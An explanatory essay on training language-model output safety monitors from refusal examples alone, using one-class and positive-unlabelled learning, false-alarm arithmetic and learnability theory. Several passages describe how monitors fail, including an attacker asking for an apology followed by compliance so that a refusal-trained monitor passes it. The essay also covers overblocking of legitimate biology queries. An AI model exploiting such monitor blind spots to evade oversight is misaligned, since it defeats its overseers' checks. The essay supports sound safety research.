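# Can safety monitors learn from examples of refusal alone?

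## Output monitors, refusals and learning from one labelled class

An output monitor is a program that reads what a language model writes and either passes it or flags it as possibly harmful. It is often a smaller model running alongside the one it monitors. Whoever runs the application decides what happens after a flag. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, list the usual options: cut the text off, replace the rest with something safe, or let the answer finish and send it to a reviewer. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, a flagged biology request to its Fable 5 model goes to a less capable model instead.

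Monitors normally learn from both safe and harmful examples. Could a monitor learn to do the same job from refusals alone, meaning replies in which a model turns down a request?

### Reading the answer, not the request

A prompt filter runs before the model responds, so it can only predict what the model would say. An output monitor checks the response itself. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a user who asks how to get into a neighbour's Wi-Fi without the password. One model declines and offers help with the user's own network, while another starts listing steps, so the same prompt produces a harmful output from only one of them.

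They then put about 6,000 prompts to seven models and had another language model judge the 41,944 replies. About 53% of the prompts were labelled malicious, but only 8.5% drew a harmful reply from at least one model. The prompt and reply labels agreed for 50.46% of the pairs, roughly the rate expected from a coin flip. Part of the disagreement arises because two of the four prompt sources use their label for prompt injection (an attempt to slip instructions past the system) rather than requests for harm. Most of it comes from models replying safely to prompts that look bad.

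An answer can also be harmful when nothing in the prompt warns of it, and no prompt filter will catch that. Lenin and colleagues describe a harmless question about pesticide toxicity whose answer drifts towards a synthesis route after several paragraphs.

Most output monitors also read the prompt, because a reply like "here is the recipe" is hard to judge without knowing what the recipe is for. The monitor may then judge the prompt and ignore the reply. Lenin and colleagues tested for this using pairs of completions to the same prompt, one safe and one harmful. The first version of their monitor classified both completions correctly in only 13.9% of the pairs.

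### Three kinds of output

A refusal declines the request and supplies none of the harmful content the user wanted. A harmless answer does all or part of what the user asked and is safe. A harmful answer supplies content that the safety policy forbids.

Refusals and harmless answers are both safe, though discussions of AI safety often pair "refused" with "safe" and "complied" with "unsafe". A recipe for lentil soup, for example, complies with a request and is harmless. Even a harmful request can get a harmless answer, as when someone asks for arson techniques and the model explains how fire investigators work. In the main training corpus for *HaloGuard 2.0*, more than half of the responses are to harmful prompts, but only 30.2% of all responses are unsafe. Another 19.7% are refusals, and the remaining responses, about half the corpus, are full or partial answers with nothing harmful in them.

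A developer's training method also affects how much of a model's safe output consists of refusals. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), from OpenAI, compares models trained to refuse with models trained to give the most useful answer the safety policy allows. OpenAI trained o3 the first way and GPT-5 Thinking the second. The newer approach probably turns some refusals into harmless answers.

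A reply that opens with "I can't help with that" and then gives the procedure anyway is a harmful answer, because only the content counts. A reply that stays on the topic of a harmful request but leaves out everything usable is harder to classify. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts it as a refusal, while under the definitions above it is a harmless answer. The monitor should pass it either way. The choice of definition matters more when collecting training examples, because a looser definition of refusal allows a more varied set of safe text.

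An invented example will help from here on. Suppose a model writes 100,000 outputs:

| Kind of output | Number | Safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 3,000 | yes |
| Harmless answers | 96,900 | yes |
| Harmful answers | 100 | no |

These numbers are invented, but the imbalance is realistic. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues assume in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that harmful inputs are a negligible share of real traffic. Only 3.66% of the replies in Mishra and colleagues' corpus were harmful, even though half its prompts were labelled malicious. In the invented traffic, 99,900 outputs are safe, and about 3% of those are refusals.

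### Why start from refusals

Much of the appeal of training on refusals alone is that nobody has to write dangerous instructions, read them for labelling or store them. *UniGuard* (2026), a paper on training safety monitors, says in its ethics statement that safety training data necessarily contains harmful material, and it asks for documentation, warnings and, where needed, access controls on any release. A team that uses only refusals can skip these precautions.

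Refusals are also easy to collect. A safety-trained model produces them whenever it gets requests it has learned to turn down, and in the invented traffic they outnumber harmful answers thirty to one. Many are easy to recognise because models tend to refuse in stock phrases, as *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) documents. People mostly agree on what a refusal is. Three annotators read 200 responses for *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) and reached substantial agreement. Software does somewhat worse. A list of phrase patterns matched the annotators' majority verdict 80% of the time, and the keyword matcher in *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found explicit refusals reliably but missed soft ones, such as a reply that objects to a stereotype without saying "I cannot".

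A more principled argument for learning from safe examples alone concerns harms that nobody has seen yet. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, point out that a classifier fitted to a fixed set of unsafe examples may generalise poorly when new attacks and new categories of harm appear. They instead model only safe data and flag whatever looks unusual, so the detector isn't tied to any particular harm. This seems right for a detector that learns from safe inputs in general, but refusals are only a small part of what is safe. A large part of the problem is whether the argument still holds when the detector learns from refusals alone.

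### What the learner gets to see

In the most limited data setting, the learner has only refusals, all known to be safe. The natural method is one-class learning, which fits a detector to examples of one class and flags anything unlike them.

A richer setting adds a sample of the model's ordinary outputs, with safe and harmful ones mixed together and unlabelled. Any running service can log these, and collecting them requires little beyond storage and care with privacy. Learning from labelled examples of one class plus unlabelled examples is called positive-unlabelled learning, or PU learning. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, distinguish it from one-class learning by its use of the unlabelled sample. They explain that PU learning is hard because an unlabelled example may belong to the other class or may be a positive that nobody labelled. Most methods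 therefore rely on the random labelling assumption, that the labelled examples are a random sample of their whole class. *In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) calls this assumption standard.

In the ordinary setting, the monitor learns from labelled examples of both safe and harmful outputs. For a sense of scale, Cunningham and colleagues trained their classifiers, which read prompts rather than outputs, on about 70,000 synthetic examples, half of them attempts to extract information about building bioweapons.

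A little notation makes the differences exact. Let r(x), a(x) and h(x) be the probability distributions of refusals, harmless answers and harmful answers, where x is whatever the monitor can read of an output. The invented traffic as a whole then has the distribution

p(x) = 0.030 r(x) + 0.969 a(x) + 0.001 h(x).

A learner given only refusals draws its examples from r. If it also has unlabelled outputs, it draws from p as well. In the ordinary setting it draws from h and from safe traffic, which mixes r and a in a ratio of about 3 to 97. The class prior is the share of safe outputs in the unlabelled sample, here 0.999, and the learner does not know it in advance. In the example, the 100,000 outputs are the unlabelled sample and the labelled refusals come from a separate batch, an arrangement Bekker and Davis call the case-control scenario.

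### Counting mistakes

A monitor usually gives each output a suspicion score and flags everything above a threshold. The false alarm rate is the fraction of safe outputs it flags, and the detection rate is the fraction of harmful answers it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates and never reduces either. A monitor that flags everything has a perfect detection rate but is useless because it also flags every safe output.

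Precision is the fraction of flagged outputs that really are harmful, and when harm is rare it can be startlingly low. Suppose a monitor catches 90 of the 100 harmful answers and flags 1% of the safe outputs. One per cent of 99,900 is 999, so there are 1,089 flags, of which 90 are deserved. Precision is about 8%. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, give the general relation, which in the present terms reads

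precision = 1 − (class prior × false alarm rate) / (share of all outputs flagged).

In the invented example, precision is 1 − (0.999 × 0.01) / 0.01089, or 0.083. A usable precision requires a very low false alarm rate. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a deployed system, which reads outputs together with their prompts, refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month of traffic. Using that figure as the false alarm rate in the example would give about 50 false alarms. With 90 harmful answers caught, precision would be around 64%.

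False alarms obstruct legitimate users and, where people review the flags, waste reviewers' time. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. In August 2026 it announced a revision that cut biology-related diversions to a weaker model by about 85% in its tests. In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms raised by monitors for AI agents, meaning models that act through software tools, concerned safe behaviour. Those figures come from benchmark data, where harm is probably more common than in live traffic.

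One feature of the false alarm rate matters a great deal when the training data consists of refusals. The rate is an average over two very different groups. In the invented traffic,

false alarm rate = 0.03 × (rate on refusals) + 0.97 × (rate on harmless answers).

Testing the monitor on a few hundred held-out refusals measures only the rate on refusals, which has a weight of 3%. The result could look very good and still be almost no guide to how the service would work for its users.

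When researchers want a single number that does not depend on a threshold, they usually report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold varies. The area under it equals the chance that a random harmful output scores above a random safe one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Like the false alarm rate, AUROC depends on which safe outputs are used.

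A high AUROC can also mislead when harm is rare. Suppose 999 safe outputs get the highest scores, followed by all 100 harmful answers and then the remaining safe outputs. The AUROC is 0.99, yet a reviewer working down from the top would read 999 safe outputs before reaching a harmful one. Cunningham and colleagues avoid ordinary AUROC for this reason and measure only the part of the curve with false alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale. Mishra and colleagues prefer the area under a curve of precision against detection rate because harm is rare in their data. McDermott and colleagues reject that reasoning as a general rule. On their analysis, the precision-based area differs from AUROC by giving more weight to mistakes among the highest scores. That may well be the right emphasis for a monitor whose top-scoring outputs go to human reviewers, but because of how the monitor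 is used rather than because harm is rare.

### The trouble with "positive"

In most papers on monitoring, a positive is a flagged output, so a "false positive" is a safe output that the monitor flags. In PU learning, the positive class is the one with labels. Here that is the safe class, so a "false positive" is a harmful output that the learner classifies as safe.

Yan and colleagues have to use both conventions. Safety is their positive class, so the safe cases hidden among the alarms are "latent positives" for the learner and "false positives" of the monitor. Their known safe examples, which set off no alarm, are positives for the learner and true negatives for the monitor. This usage isn't an error, but it makes the literature easy to misread. The terms "false alarm" and "labelled class" avoid the problem.

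### The question in these terms

A learner has unlimited refusals and perhaps the 100,000 unlabelled outputs. It must produce a monitor that flags most of the 100 harmful answers and almost none of the 96,900 harmless ones, without a labelled example of either. We can first set aside practical difficulties such as small samples and weak models by imagining unlimited data. The line between harmless and harmful answers is identifiable if perfect knowledge of the distributions r and p would determine it. In that case, only engineering problems remain. Otherwise, more refusals cannot help, and we have to ask what else the learner needs.

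## What refusals look like and how reliably they are safe

Training a monitor on refusals depends on two assumptions. The refusals must be safe, and they must resemble the model's other safe output closely enough to teach the monitor something about it. The evidence for the first assumption is fairly good, with some exceptions. The second looks false, at least for the models researchers have measured.

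### Where a refusal ends

A refusal, as defined here, contains no harmful content, so it is always safe. But in practice, teams collect whatever their annotators or software label a refusal, and that label usually depends on whether the reply declines, not on what else it contains. In *WILDGUARD*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) gave their annotators unusually careful rules for borderline cases. Their model, WildGuard, is an open classifier that separately classifies whether a prompt is harmful, whether the reply refuses, and whether the reply is harmful.

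To keep the examples harmless, suppose that a safety policy forbids only one thing, which is revealing the murderer in a detective novel.

| Form of reply | Example | Refusal under the WildGuard rules? | Reveals the murderer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | "I won't give away the ending." | yes | no |
| Redirecting refusal | "I won't give away the ending, but I can suggest similar novels." | yes | no |
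| Selective refusal | Summarises the early chapters and declines to name the murderer | yes | no |
| Refusal, then compliance | "I can't reveal the ending. Anyway, it was the butler." | no | yes |
| Compliance with a disclaimer | "Spoiler warning: it was the butler." | no | yes |
| Hidden compliance | A short story in which a detective explains that it was the butler | no | yes |
| Incorrect compliance | Names the murderer from a different novel | no | no |
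| Correction | "That novel has no murder in it." | no | no |

Refusals are least reliably safe when they are selective, meaning the model declines part of a request and answers the rest. Suppose a user asks for the murderer's name and a rude limerick about the novelist, and the model declines the limerick but names the murderer. The rules count this reply as a refusal, even though it contains what the policy forbids. WildGuard's separate question about harm should catch it, but when Rao and colleagues used GPT-4 as a classifier, their prompt asked about harm only for replies that did not refuse. A team that keeps only the refusal label would treat this reply as a safe example.

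A selective refusal that leaves out the forbidden part is a harmless answer. Such replies would be valuable training data because they contain ordinary helpful text.

A refusal's explanation can also reveal some of the information the model is withholding. For example, a model might say that it can't name the murderer because knowing it was a servant would ruin the book. Zhang and colleagues raise a more serious concern, that a refusal explaining why an activity is dangerous may tell the reader about a hazard they didn't know existed.

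### How often a refusal contains harm

Zhang and colleagues tested whether refusals contain harmful detail. They gave 520 harmful instructions to four versions of Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o then judged whether each reply was a refusal and rated how specific any harmful content was on a five-point scale. It classed 1,222 replies as refusals and rated all of them below the middle of the scale. This is weaker evidence that refusals are safe than it seems, because Zhang and colleagues told GPT-4o to count a reply as a refusal if it did not provide the harmful content, so a reply with usable detail was unlikely to be classed as one.

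A second rubric scored replies against a usage policy from 1 (safest) to 5. Of 998 refusals from the three safety-trained versions, 96.3% scored 1. The group averages imply that the remaining 37 or so averaged about 3, the score at which the paper starts to count a reply as harmful. So between 1% and 4% of refusals were harmful by this measure, although the other rubric found none. Longer refusals scored slightly worse. The correlation was weak (0.21), but it fits the worry about explanations.

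*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) looked for replies that open as if complying and then decline. It found 31 among 8,512 refusals from seven open models, or 0.36%. In 29 of the 31, the model declined before giving any of the requested content, typically right after an offer to help, so those 29 would not make a sample of refusals unsafe. The dangerous order is refusal followed by compliance, which this count doesn't cover.

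Both studies also cut replies off early, Zhang and colleagues at 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) and Howard and colleagues at 128. A reply that starts with an apology, avoids the subject for two paragraphs and then gives the harmful procedure would look like a refusal in either study. This gap matters because a late turn towards harm is most likely to go unnoticed in a long answer.

Each reply also has to be labeled separately, even when the model is known to refuse the prompt. Howard and colleagues identified the prompts each model refused when it always chose its likeliest next token, then drew ten replies to each of those prompts with ordinary randomness. Depending on the model, between 3% and 17% of the prompts produced at least one coherent reply that did not refuse. Treating every reply to a refused prompt as a refusal will therefore put some compliant replies in the refusal data.

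### How well people and software recognise refusals

People agree more on whether a reply is a refusal than on whether it is harmful. The three annotators of Rao and colleagues' test set reached a Fleiss kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.72 for refusal and 0.50 for harm.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) tested how well software identifies refusals in replies to XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that mixes unsafe requests with innocent ones that sound unsafe, such as how to kill a computer process. Three of the researchers labelled every reply. On the 401 replies where all three agreed, WildGuard matched their label 96.3% of the time and a list of stock phrases matched it 90.0% of the time. The phrase patterns in *Defensive Refusal Bias* reached only 80% on other replies, so the accuracy of a phrase list evidently depends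 a good deal on the text it is applied to.

The three researchers disagreed about the remaining 11% or so of replies. When asked where to take a friend for dinner, a model asked what food the friend liked. When asked how to annihilate bed bugs, it said that as an AI it couldn't give specific pest control advice, then offered general information. WildGuard classified both replies as refusals. Its agreement with the researchers' majority view drops to 89.5% when the disputed replies are included.

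Howard and colleagues found errors in the same direction when they compared a panel of three classifiers with three human readers on 50 replies. The readers accepted all 25 of the panel's non-refusal labels but rejected 5 of its 25 refusal labels. Two of those five replies turned down requests about fictional things, such as the GPS coordinates of Wonderland. The sample is small, so the true share of rejected refusal labels could be from about 9% to 39%. Still, the pattern suggests that software labels too many replies as refusals rather than too few.

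### What a few wrong labels do

Whether this matters depends on which answers are mislabeled as refusals. The bed bug reply is a safe answer, and including it probably helps the monitor because it adds a little of the ordinary helpful text that refusals lack.

Harmful answers labelled as refusals cause a different problem. Suppose 10 of the 100 harmful answers in the invented traffic open with an apology and then comply, and a phrase list labels all 10 as refusals. The labelled sample now holds 3,010 outputs, of which 99.7% are safe. But a tenth of the harmful answers in the traffic now carry a safe label, and they are the ones that most resemble refusals.

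In the earlier notation, the learner's examples no longer come from r(x) but from

(1 − ε) r(x) + ε h\*(x),

where h\* is the distribution of harmful answers that look like refusals and ε is the share of wrong labels, here about 0.003. More data of the same kind leaves ε unchanged. A learner that trusts its labels will only grow more confident that an apology followed by instructions is safe, and an attacker can ask a model for exactly that format. Some methods discard the oddest few per cent of their training examples, which may remove part of the contamination, provided that the bad examples look odd.

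A team could check the refusals with a harm classifier such as WildGuard before training, but its monitor would then no longer learn from refusals alone. WildGuard learned from about 87,000 labelled items, including harmful replies, so the monitor would depend indirectly on labelled harmful data.

The team could avoid this with a stricter filter that accepts only short replies consisting entirely of a stock phrase. This would make the sample almost certainly pure, but also even more uniform, and refusals already vary little.

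### How narrow refusals are

To measure that variety, Zhang and colleagues gave two open models 1,000 safe and 1,000 harmful instructions from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, and counted how often each five-word opening appeared in the replies. The most common opening accounted for about 1% of replies to safe instructions and more than 20% of replies to harmful ones. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's replies to harmful instructions began "I cannot provide information".

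Comparing only the openings might exaggerate how similar the replies are, so the researchers also computed self-BLEU, which scores each reply by how many of its word sequences recur in the other replies, then averages the scores. A set of identical replies gets 1, and a set with no shared phrasing gets close to 0. Zhang and colleagues set the threshold between varied and collapsed text at 0.5, which cleanly separated ordinary answers from refusals in every model they studied.

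They next tested what a model learns when it learns to refuse. They trained Llama 3 to answer harmful instructions with a fixed refusal, a fixed sentence unrelated to refusing, or a safe reply written for the particular request. Within about 100 training steps, the model reproduced either fixed sentence almost perfectly, even for harmful prompts it had not seen in training. It never matched the tailored replies nearly as closely.

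This is partly true by construction, since any constant sentence is easy to memorise. Gradients give the size and direction of the changes that training makes to a model. They were similar in size for the fixed refusal and the unrelated sentence (58.6 and 54.4), but much smaller for a tailored reply (7.3). These figures come from a single batch of four prompts, so they are suggestive at most.

A monitor can learn almost nothing about a request from a stock refusal, because models give the same sentence in reply to questions about explosives and questions about tax fraud. A thousand such refusals provide little more information than ten, and they are far from the random sample of safe outputs that most PU methods assume.

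Models refuse for different reasons, not all of them about safety. Joad and colleagues gathered 11 sets of prompts that models decline or wrongly refuse, including requests that exceed a model's abilities, requests with missing information and questions that treat the model as a person. For each set, they computed a direction in the model's internal activations that separates those prompts from ordinary ones. Pairs of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. A monitor that reads activations might therefore detect more variety than one that reads text. But the researchers measured the activations just before the reply began, so the directions may reflect the request more than the refusal.

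Sampling settings also affect how refusals begin. Howard and colleagues found that 87 of 91 refusals from one Qwen model began "I'm sorry, but I" when the model always output its most likely next token. With ordinary randomness (a temperature of 1), 76% of its refusals still used a known stock opening, and at a temperature of 2, 51% did.

A determined team could collect a fairly varied set of refusals, but the set would include no examples of helpful answers. A refusal over a missing attachment differs from a refusal to help with fraud, but neither contains a recipe, a working program or an explanation of compound interest, and most safe output consists of things like these.

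### Fewer refusals and more limited answers

Most measurements of narrowness come from fairly small open models, and Zhang and colleagues note that many recent systems acknowledge the user's situation and suggest alternatives instead of giving a one-line refusal. The narrowness of refusals depends on how developers train models, and developers can change it. Zhang and colleagues weakened an open model's tendency to refuse, then had it explain why each harmful instruction was harmful. The share of replies with stock openings fell from 93.9% to 0.2%, and the average length rose from 36 words to 117.

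OpenAI's safe-completion training, which *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* introduced in August 2025, goes further by replacing many refusals. Older training teaches the model to decide whether to help or refuse based mostly on the request. Safe-completion training scores the reply instead. It penalises content that breaks the safety policy, more heavily for more serious breaches, and rewards safe replies according to how useful they are. A refusal can still earn a reward if it gives a reason and offers a safe alternative. For example, if a user asks how lock-picking works, a model trained to refuse might decline because the question could come from a burglar, while a model trained on safe completions might explain pins and springs in general terms but leave out how to open a particular lock.

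This is good for users but bad for a monitor that learns from refusals. Suppose the change turns 2,000 of the 3,000 refusals in the invented traffic into limited answers. Refusals then make up 1% of safe output instead of 3%. The labelled sample contains none of the 2,000 new harmless answers, which are among the hardest outputs to tell from harmful ones because they cover the same topics.

Refusal rates in ordinary use are hard to establish because most published rates come from test sets full of harmful or harmful-sounding prompts. In Howard and colleagues' tests, about half the prompts called for a refusal, and the seven models refused between 42% and 50% of all prompts. The models also failed to answer roughly 6% to 15% of harmless prompts from WildJailbreak, one of the three test sets. Many such prompts are designed to resemble harmful ones, so the rate for everyday requests should be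 far lower.

If 1% of real requests deserve a refusal, and the model refuses 90% of those and wrongly refuses 0.5% of everything else, then refusals make up about 1.4% of all outputs. That is less than half the share in the invented traffic, and more than a third of those refusals are of harmless requests. All three input rates are guesses, but refusals will stay a small share of outputs unless a service attracts a great deal of abuse or refuses far too much, so nearly all the safe output a monitor has to pass will be of a kind missing from its labelled examples.

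## What a detector fitted only to refusals learns

A team with only refusals can still use one-class learning to train a detector, which will flag text that doesn't resemble a refusal. Whether it also detects harm depends on choices that the refusal examples don't inform, mainly how to represent outputs as numbers and what to compare the refusals with.

### Drawing a boundary around one class

One-class learning represents each output as a list of numbers, called features, such as word counts or a language model's activations on the text. The learner estimates how densely the labelled examples, here refusals, are packed in each part of feature space. It then takes the smallest region that holds a chosen fraction of them, say 95%, and flags everything outside it. If r(x) is the density of refusals at point x, this region is the set of points where r(x) exceeds some level t, because swapping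 any of those points for ones where refusals are less dense would take more space to hold the same 95%.

The Mahalanobis distance gives a simple version. The learner computes the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the refusals, then scores each output by

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

With a single feature, the Mahalanobis distance is the number of standard deviations between an output and the average refusal. With several features, it measures distance in each direction relative to the refusals' spread in that direction. Suppose two features are uncorrelated, and refusals have a standard deviation of 1 on the first and 0.1 on the second. An output 3 units from the mean along the first feature scores 3, while an output 1 unit from the mean along the second scores 10.

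Stock refusals are so alike that many features will have very little variance, and ordinary answers that differ on those features will get enormous scores. If a feature never varies, for example because no refusal contains a line of code, the covariance matrix has no inverse and the score can't be computed. Engineers usually fix this by adding a small constant to every variance, but that constant then determines how suspicious a line of code is, and the refusals provide no evidence about what it should be.

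The one-class support vector machine, which Schölkopf et al. (2001) describe in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, looks for the boundary directly instead of estimating the density first. Given n refusals, it solves

minimise ½‖w‖² − b + (1/(νn)) Σᵢ ξᵢ
subject to w·φ(xᵢ) ≥ b − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

Here φ maps each output into a space with more dimensions, usually through a kernel, a function that measures how similar two outputs are. The vector w and the number b define a plane in that space. The method pushes the plane as far from the origin as possible while keeping most refusals on the far side, and ξᵢ is how far refusal i falls short of the plane. The detector flags an output when w·φ(x) < b. An ordinary support vector machine separates two classes, and in this version the origin takes the place of the missing class.

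The setting ν, between 0 and 1, is an upper limit on the fraction of training refusals that the detector flags and a lower limit on the fraction that become support vectors, the examples that fix the boundary. With 3,000 refusals and ν = 0.05, the detector flags at most 150 of them. In large samples, ν is also roughly the share of new refusals that the detector will flag. So ν controls the false alarm rate on refusals but not on harmless answers.

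Tax and Duin (1999), in *Data Domain Description using Support Vectors*, enclose the examples in a sphere instead. Chang, Lee and Lin write the problem as

minimise R² + C Σᵢ ξᵢ
subject to ‖φ(xᵢ) − a‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0,

where a is the centre, R is the radius and C is the price of leaving a refusal outside. The detector flags any output farther than R from the centre. With the popular Gaussian kernel, which depends only on the distance between two outputs, the sphere and the plane give the same boundary if C = 1/(νn).

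The team still has to choose the width of the kernel. A narrow kernel puts a small region around each refusal, and a wide one merges these into a single broad region. If the team had two labelled classes, it could try several widths and keep the one that makes the fewest mistakes. With one class, as Tax and Duin (2001) point out, the data support only one side of the boundary, so it is hard to decide how tightly it should fit. Testing on held-out refusals doesn't show which width is best, because a region that contains all possible text would contain every one of them. *Support Vector Data Description*, a later paper by Tax and Duin (2004), uses negative examples to tighten the boundary. For an output monitor, these would be labelled harmful answers, which the team doesn't have.

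### The reference distribution

A one-class method never sees a harmful answer, so the contrast between refusals and everything else has to come from somewhere other than the data. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, made this explicit. In their formulation the user picks a reference distribution m(x), and an output counts as anomalous when refusals are rare there relative to the reference:

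r(x) / m(x) ≤ t.

They then show that finding the anomalies is a two-class problem. Label the refusals as one class, draw artificial examples of the other class from m, and give the two groups weights of 1/(1+t) and t/(1+t). In that mixture, the probability that an output at x is a refusal is

r(x) / (r(x) + t m(x)),

which exceeds one half exactly when r(x)/m(x) exceeds t. A classifier that approaches the lowest possible error on the mixture therefore approaches the anomaly boundary as well.

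Engineers were already generating fake anomalies and training classifiers on them, and the theorem justified this practice and provided a way to compare detectors on test data. But it also means that the artificial examples stand in for harmful answers, whether or not they resemble them. Steinwart and colleagues observe that many popular methods, including Gaussian mixtures and nearest-neighbour density estimates, implicitly assume that the reference is uniform. For a monitor, that amounts to assuming that harm is spread evenly over the whole feature space.

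The choice of reference distribution can change whether a detector flags an output, even when the refusals stay the same. Suppose refusals follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, N(0, 1), on a single feature, and each detector is set to flag 5% of refusals. With a uniform reference, the detector passes everything between −1.96 and 1.96, so it flags an output at −4. If the team expects harmful answers to follow N(7, 2²) and uses that as the reference, the detector passes everything between about −6.3 and 1.64, including the output at −4.

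Changing the features has a similar effect, because the "smallest region" depends on how size is measured. Suppose the lengths of refusals follow an exponential distribution with an average of 40 words. The smallest region holding 95% of them runs from 0 to about 120 words if length is measured in words, and from about 1.7 to about 191 words if it is measured on a logarithmic scale. The detector that counts words flags a 150-word answer and passes a one-word answer, while the detector that uses logarithms does the opposite, even though both accept 95% of the same refusals.

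A detector fitted only to refusals could work well with the right features. A feature that measured the amount of dangerous detail in an output would be near zero for refusals and harmless answers, and high for harmful answers. A feature that measured useful detail of any kind would also be near zero for refusals, but it would be high for harmless answers such as a lentil soup recipe. A team looking only at refusals would have no reason to prefer one feature over the other. If a language model's activations contain the better feature, the knowledge of harm came from that model's training text.

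One-class detection has worked well in other fields, and the applications that Steinwart and colleagues list, such as monitoring jet engine vibrations and detecting network intrusions, suggest why. An engineer can record an engine over its whole range of normal operation, so anything outside that range deserves attention. A detector fitted only to refusals is more like one fitted to recordings of an idling engine, which would raise an alarm at every take-off. It will flag ordinary answers as well as harmful ones, because refusals are only part of a model's normal behavior.

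### A one-dimensional example

The single feature above is enough to show both problems, too many false alarms and an unreliable ranking. Refusals follow N(0, 1), and the detector flags any output with |x| > 1.96. Let harmless answers follow N(6, 2²), so they are centred far from refusals and vary more.

The detector flags 5% of refusals, as designed, and about 98% of harmless answers. In the invented traffic, that comes to 150 refusals and about 94,800 harmless answers. Raising the threshold to 2.58, so that only 1% of refusals count as unusual, barely helps. The detector still flags about 96% of harmless answers.

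How well the detector does on harmful answers depends on how far they are from refusals. They might be slightly farther away than harmless answers are, perhaps because they go into more detail, or slightly nearer, because models that comply with a harmful request tend to hedge. The table compares these two possibilities, using |x| as the suspicion score.

| | Harmful answers follow N(7, 2²) | Harmful answers follow N(5, 2²) |
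|---|---|---|
| Detection rate at the 1.96 threshold | 99% | 94% |
| AUROC, harmful answers against refusals | above 0.99 | about 0.98 |
| AUROC, harmful answers against harmless answers | about 0.64 | about 0.36 |

The detector achieves its high detection rates by flagging nearly everything. Of roughly 95,000 flagged outputs, fewer than 100 are harmful, so its precision is 0.1%, no better than picking outputs at random.

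The bottom row is simple to derive because nearly all the answers have positive values, so distance ranks them by x. The difference between a random harmful answer and a random harmless one follows a normal distribution with variance 4 + 4 = 8 and a mean of 1 or −1. The chance that it is positive is Φ(1/√8), about 0.64, or Φ(−1/√8), about 0.36, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the second case, where harmful answers follow N(5, 2²), a reviewer who started from the highest scores would do worse than one who read in random order.

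Refusals follow N(0, 1) in both columns, so no number of them can show which column is true. Any given sample of refusals is as likely under one column as under the other, so a training procedure that uses only refusals, however sophisticated, will produce the same detectors with the same probabilities in both cases.

With a much higher threshold of 10, the detector would flag only about 2% of harmless answers, but it would catch only about 7% of harmful answers in one case and 0.6% in the other. The example is deliberately difficult, and a high threshold would separate harmful answers from harmless ones well if the harmful answers were centred at 20. But the team would have to know where harmless answers end to set that threshold. The refusals all lie near 0, so the team can't use them to choose between 5, 10 and 50.

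### What a complete list of safe outputs would teach

Learning theorists have studied an easier version of this problem since the 1960s. The learner sees members of an unknown set but no labelled non-members. For a monitor, that set is everything safe.

In 1967 E. Mark Gold defined identification in the limit, which Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) restate in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. An adversary picks one set from a known collection and lists its members one at a time, in any order and with repeats allowed, as long as every member eventually appears. After each item the learner guesses which set it is. The learner succeeds if, after some finite number of steps, its guess is correct and never changes, though it need not be able to tell when this happens.

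Even so, no learner can succeed on some very simple collections. One such collection contains the set of all positive whole numbers and every finite set {1, 2, ..., n}. The adversary lists 1 repeatedly until the learner guesses {1}, which it must eventually do or else fail on that set. The adversary then adds 2 and repeats 1 and 2 until the learner guesses {1, 2}, and so on. The adversary eventually lists every positive whole number, but the learner never stops changing its guess.

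The same difficulty could easily arise with a safety policy. If the numbers stand for levels of detail in an explanation of a hazardous process, the policy might allow every level or only levels 1 to n. Safe examples at levels 1 to n fit both policies, and only an answer at level n + 1 labelled harmful would distinguish them.

Dana Angluin found the exact condition for success in 1980. Each set in the collection needs a "tell-tale", a finite group of its members such that no smaller set in the collection contains the whole group. The multiples of a given number satisfy this. For the collection {multiples of 1}, {multiples of 2}, {multiples of 3} and so on, the learner can guess the multiples of the smallest number it has seen, and it will be right as soon as that number appears. (Karbasi and colleagues give this collection as an impossible case, which is a slip, but their theorems don't depend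 on it.)

This success requires the complete list. If the learner saw only multiples of 60, it would see the same list whether the true set was the multiples of 2, of 3 or of 5, and the method would settle on the multiples of 60. A learner that sees only refusals has the same problem, so Angluin's positive result does not apply to it. The impossibility results still apply, because a learner with a complete list of safe outputs could ignore the ones that aren't refusals and so do anything a refusal-only learner can.

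Karbasi and colleagues extended the theory to hallucinations, meaning false statements from a language model. Their detector receives a list of all true statements and can check whether the model would produce any given statement. It must eventually decide, correctly and permanently, whether the model ever produces a false one. They prove that this is possible for a collection of candidate sets of true statements exactly when the collection is identifiable in the limit.

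In the easy direction of the proof, a learner that has identified the set of true statements can detect falsehoods by checking more and more of the model's statements against that set. In the other direction, a learner runs the detector on each candidate set as though that set were a model's output. The list of true statements eventually rules out any candidate that omits a truth, and the detector rules out any candidate that contains a falsehood, which leaves only the correct set.

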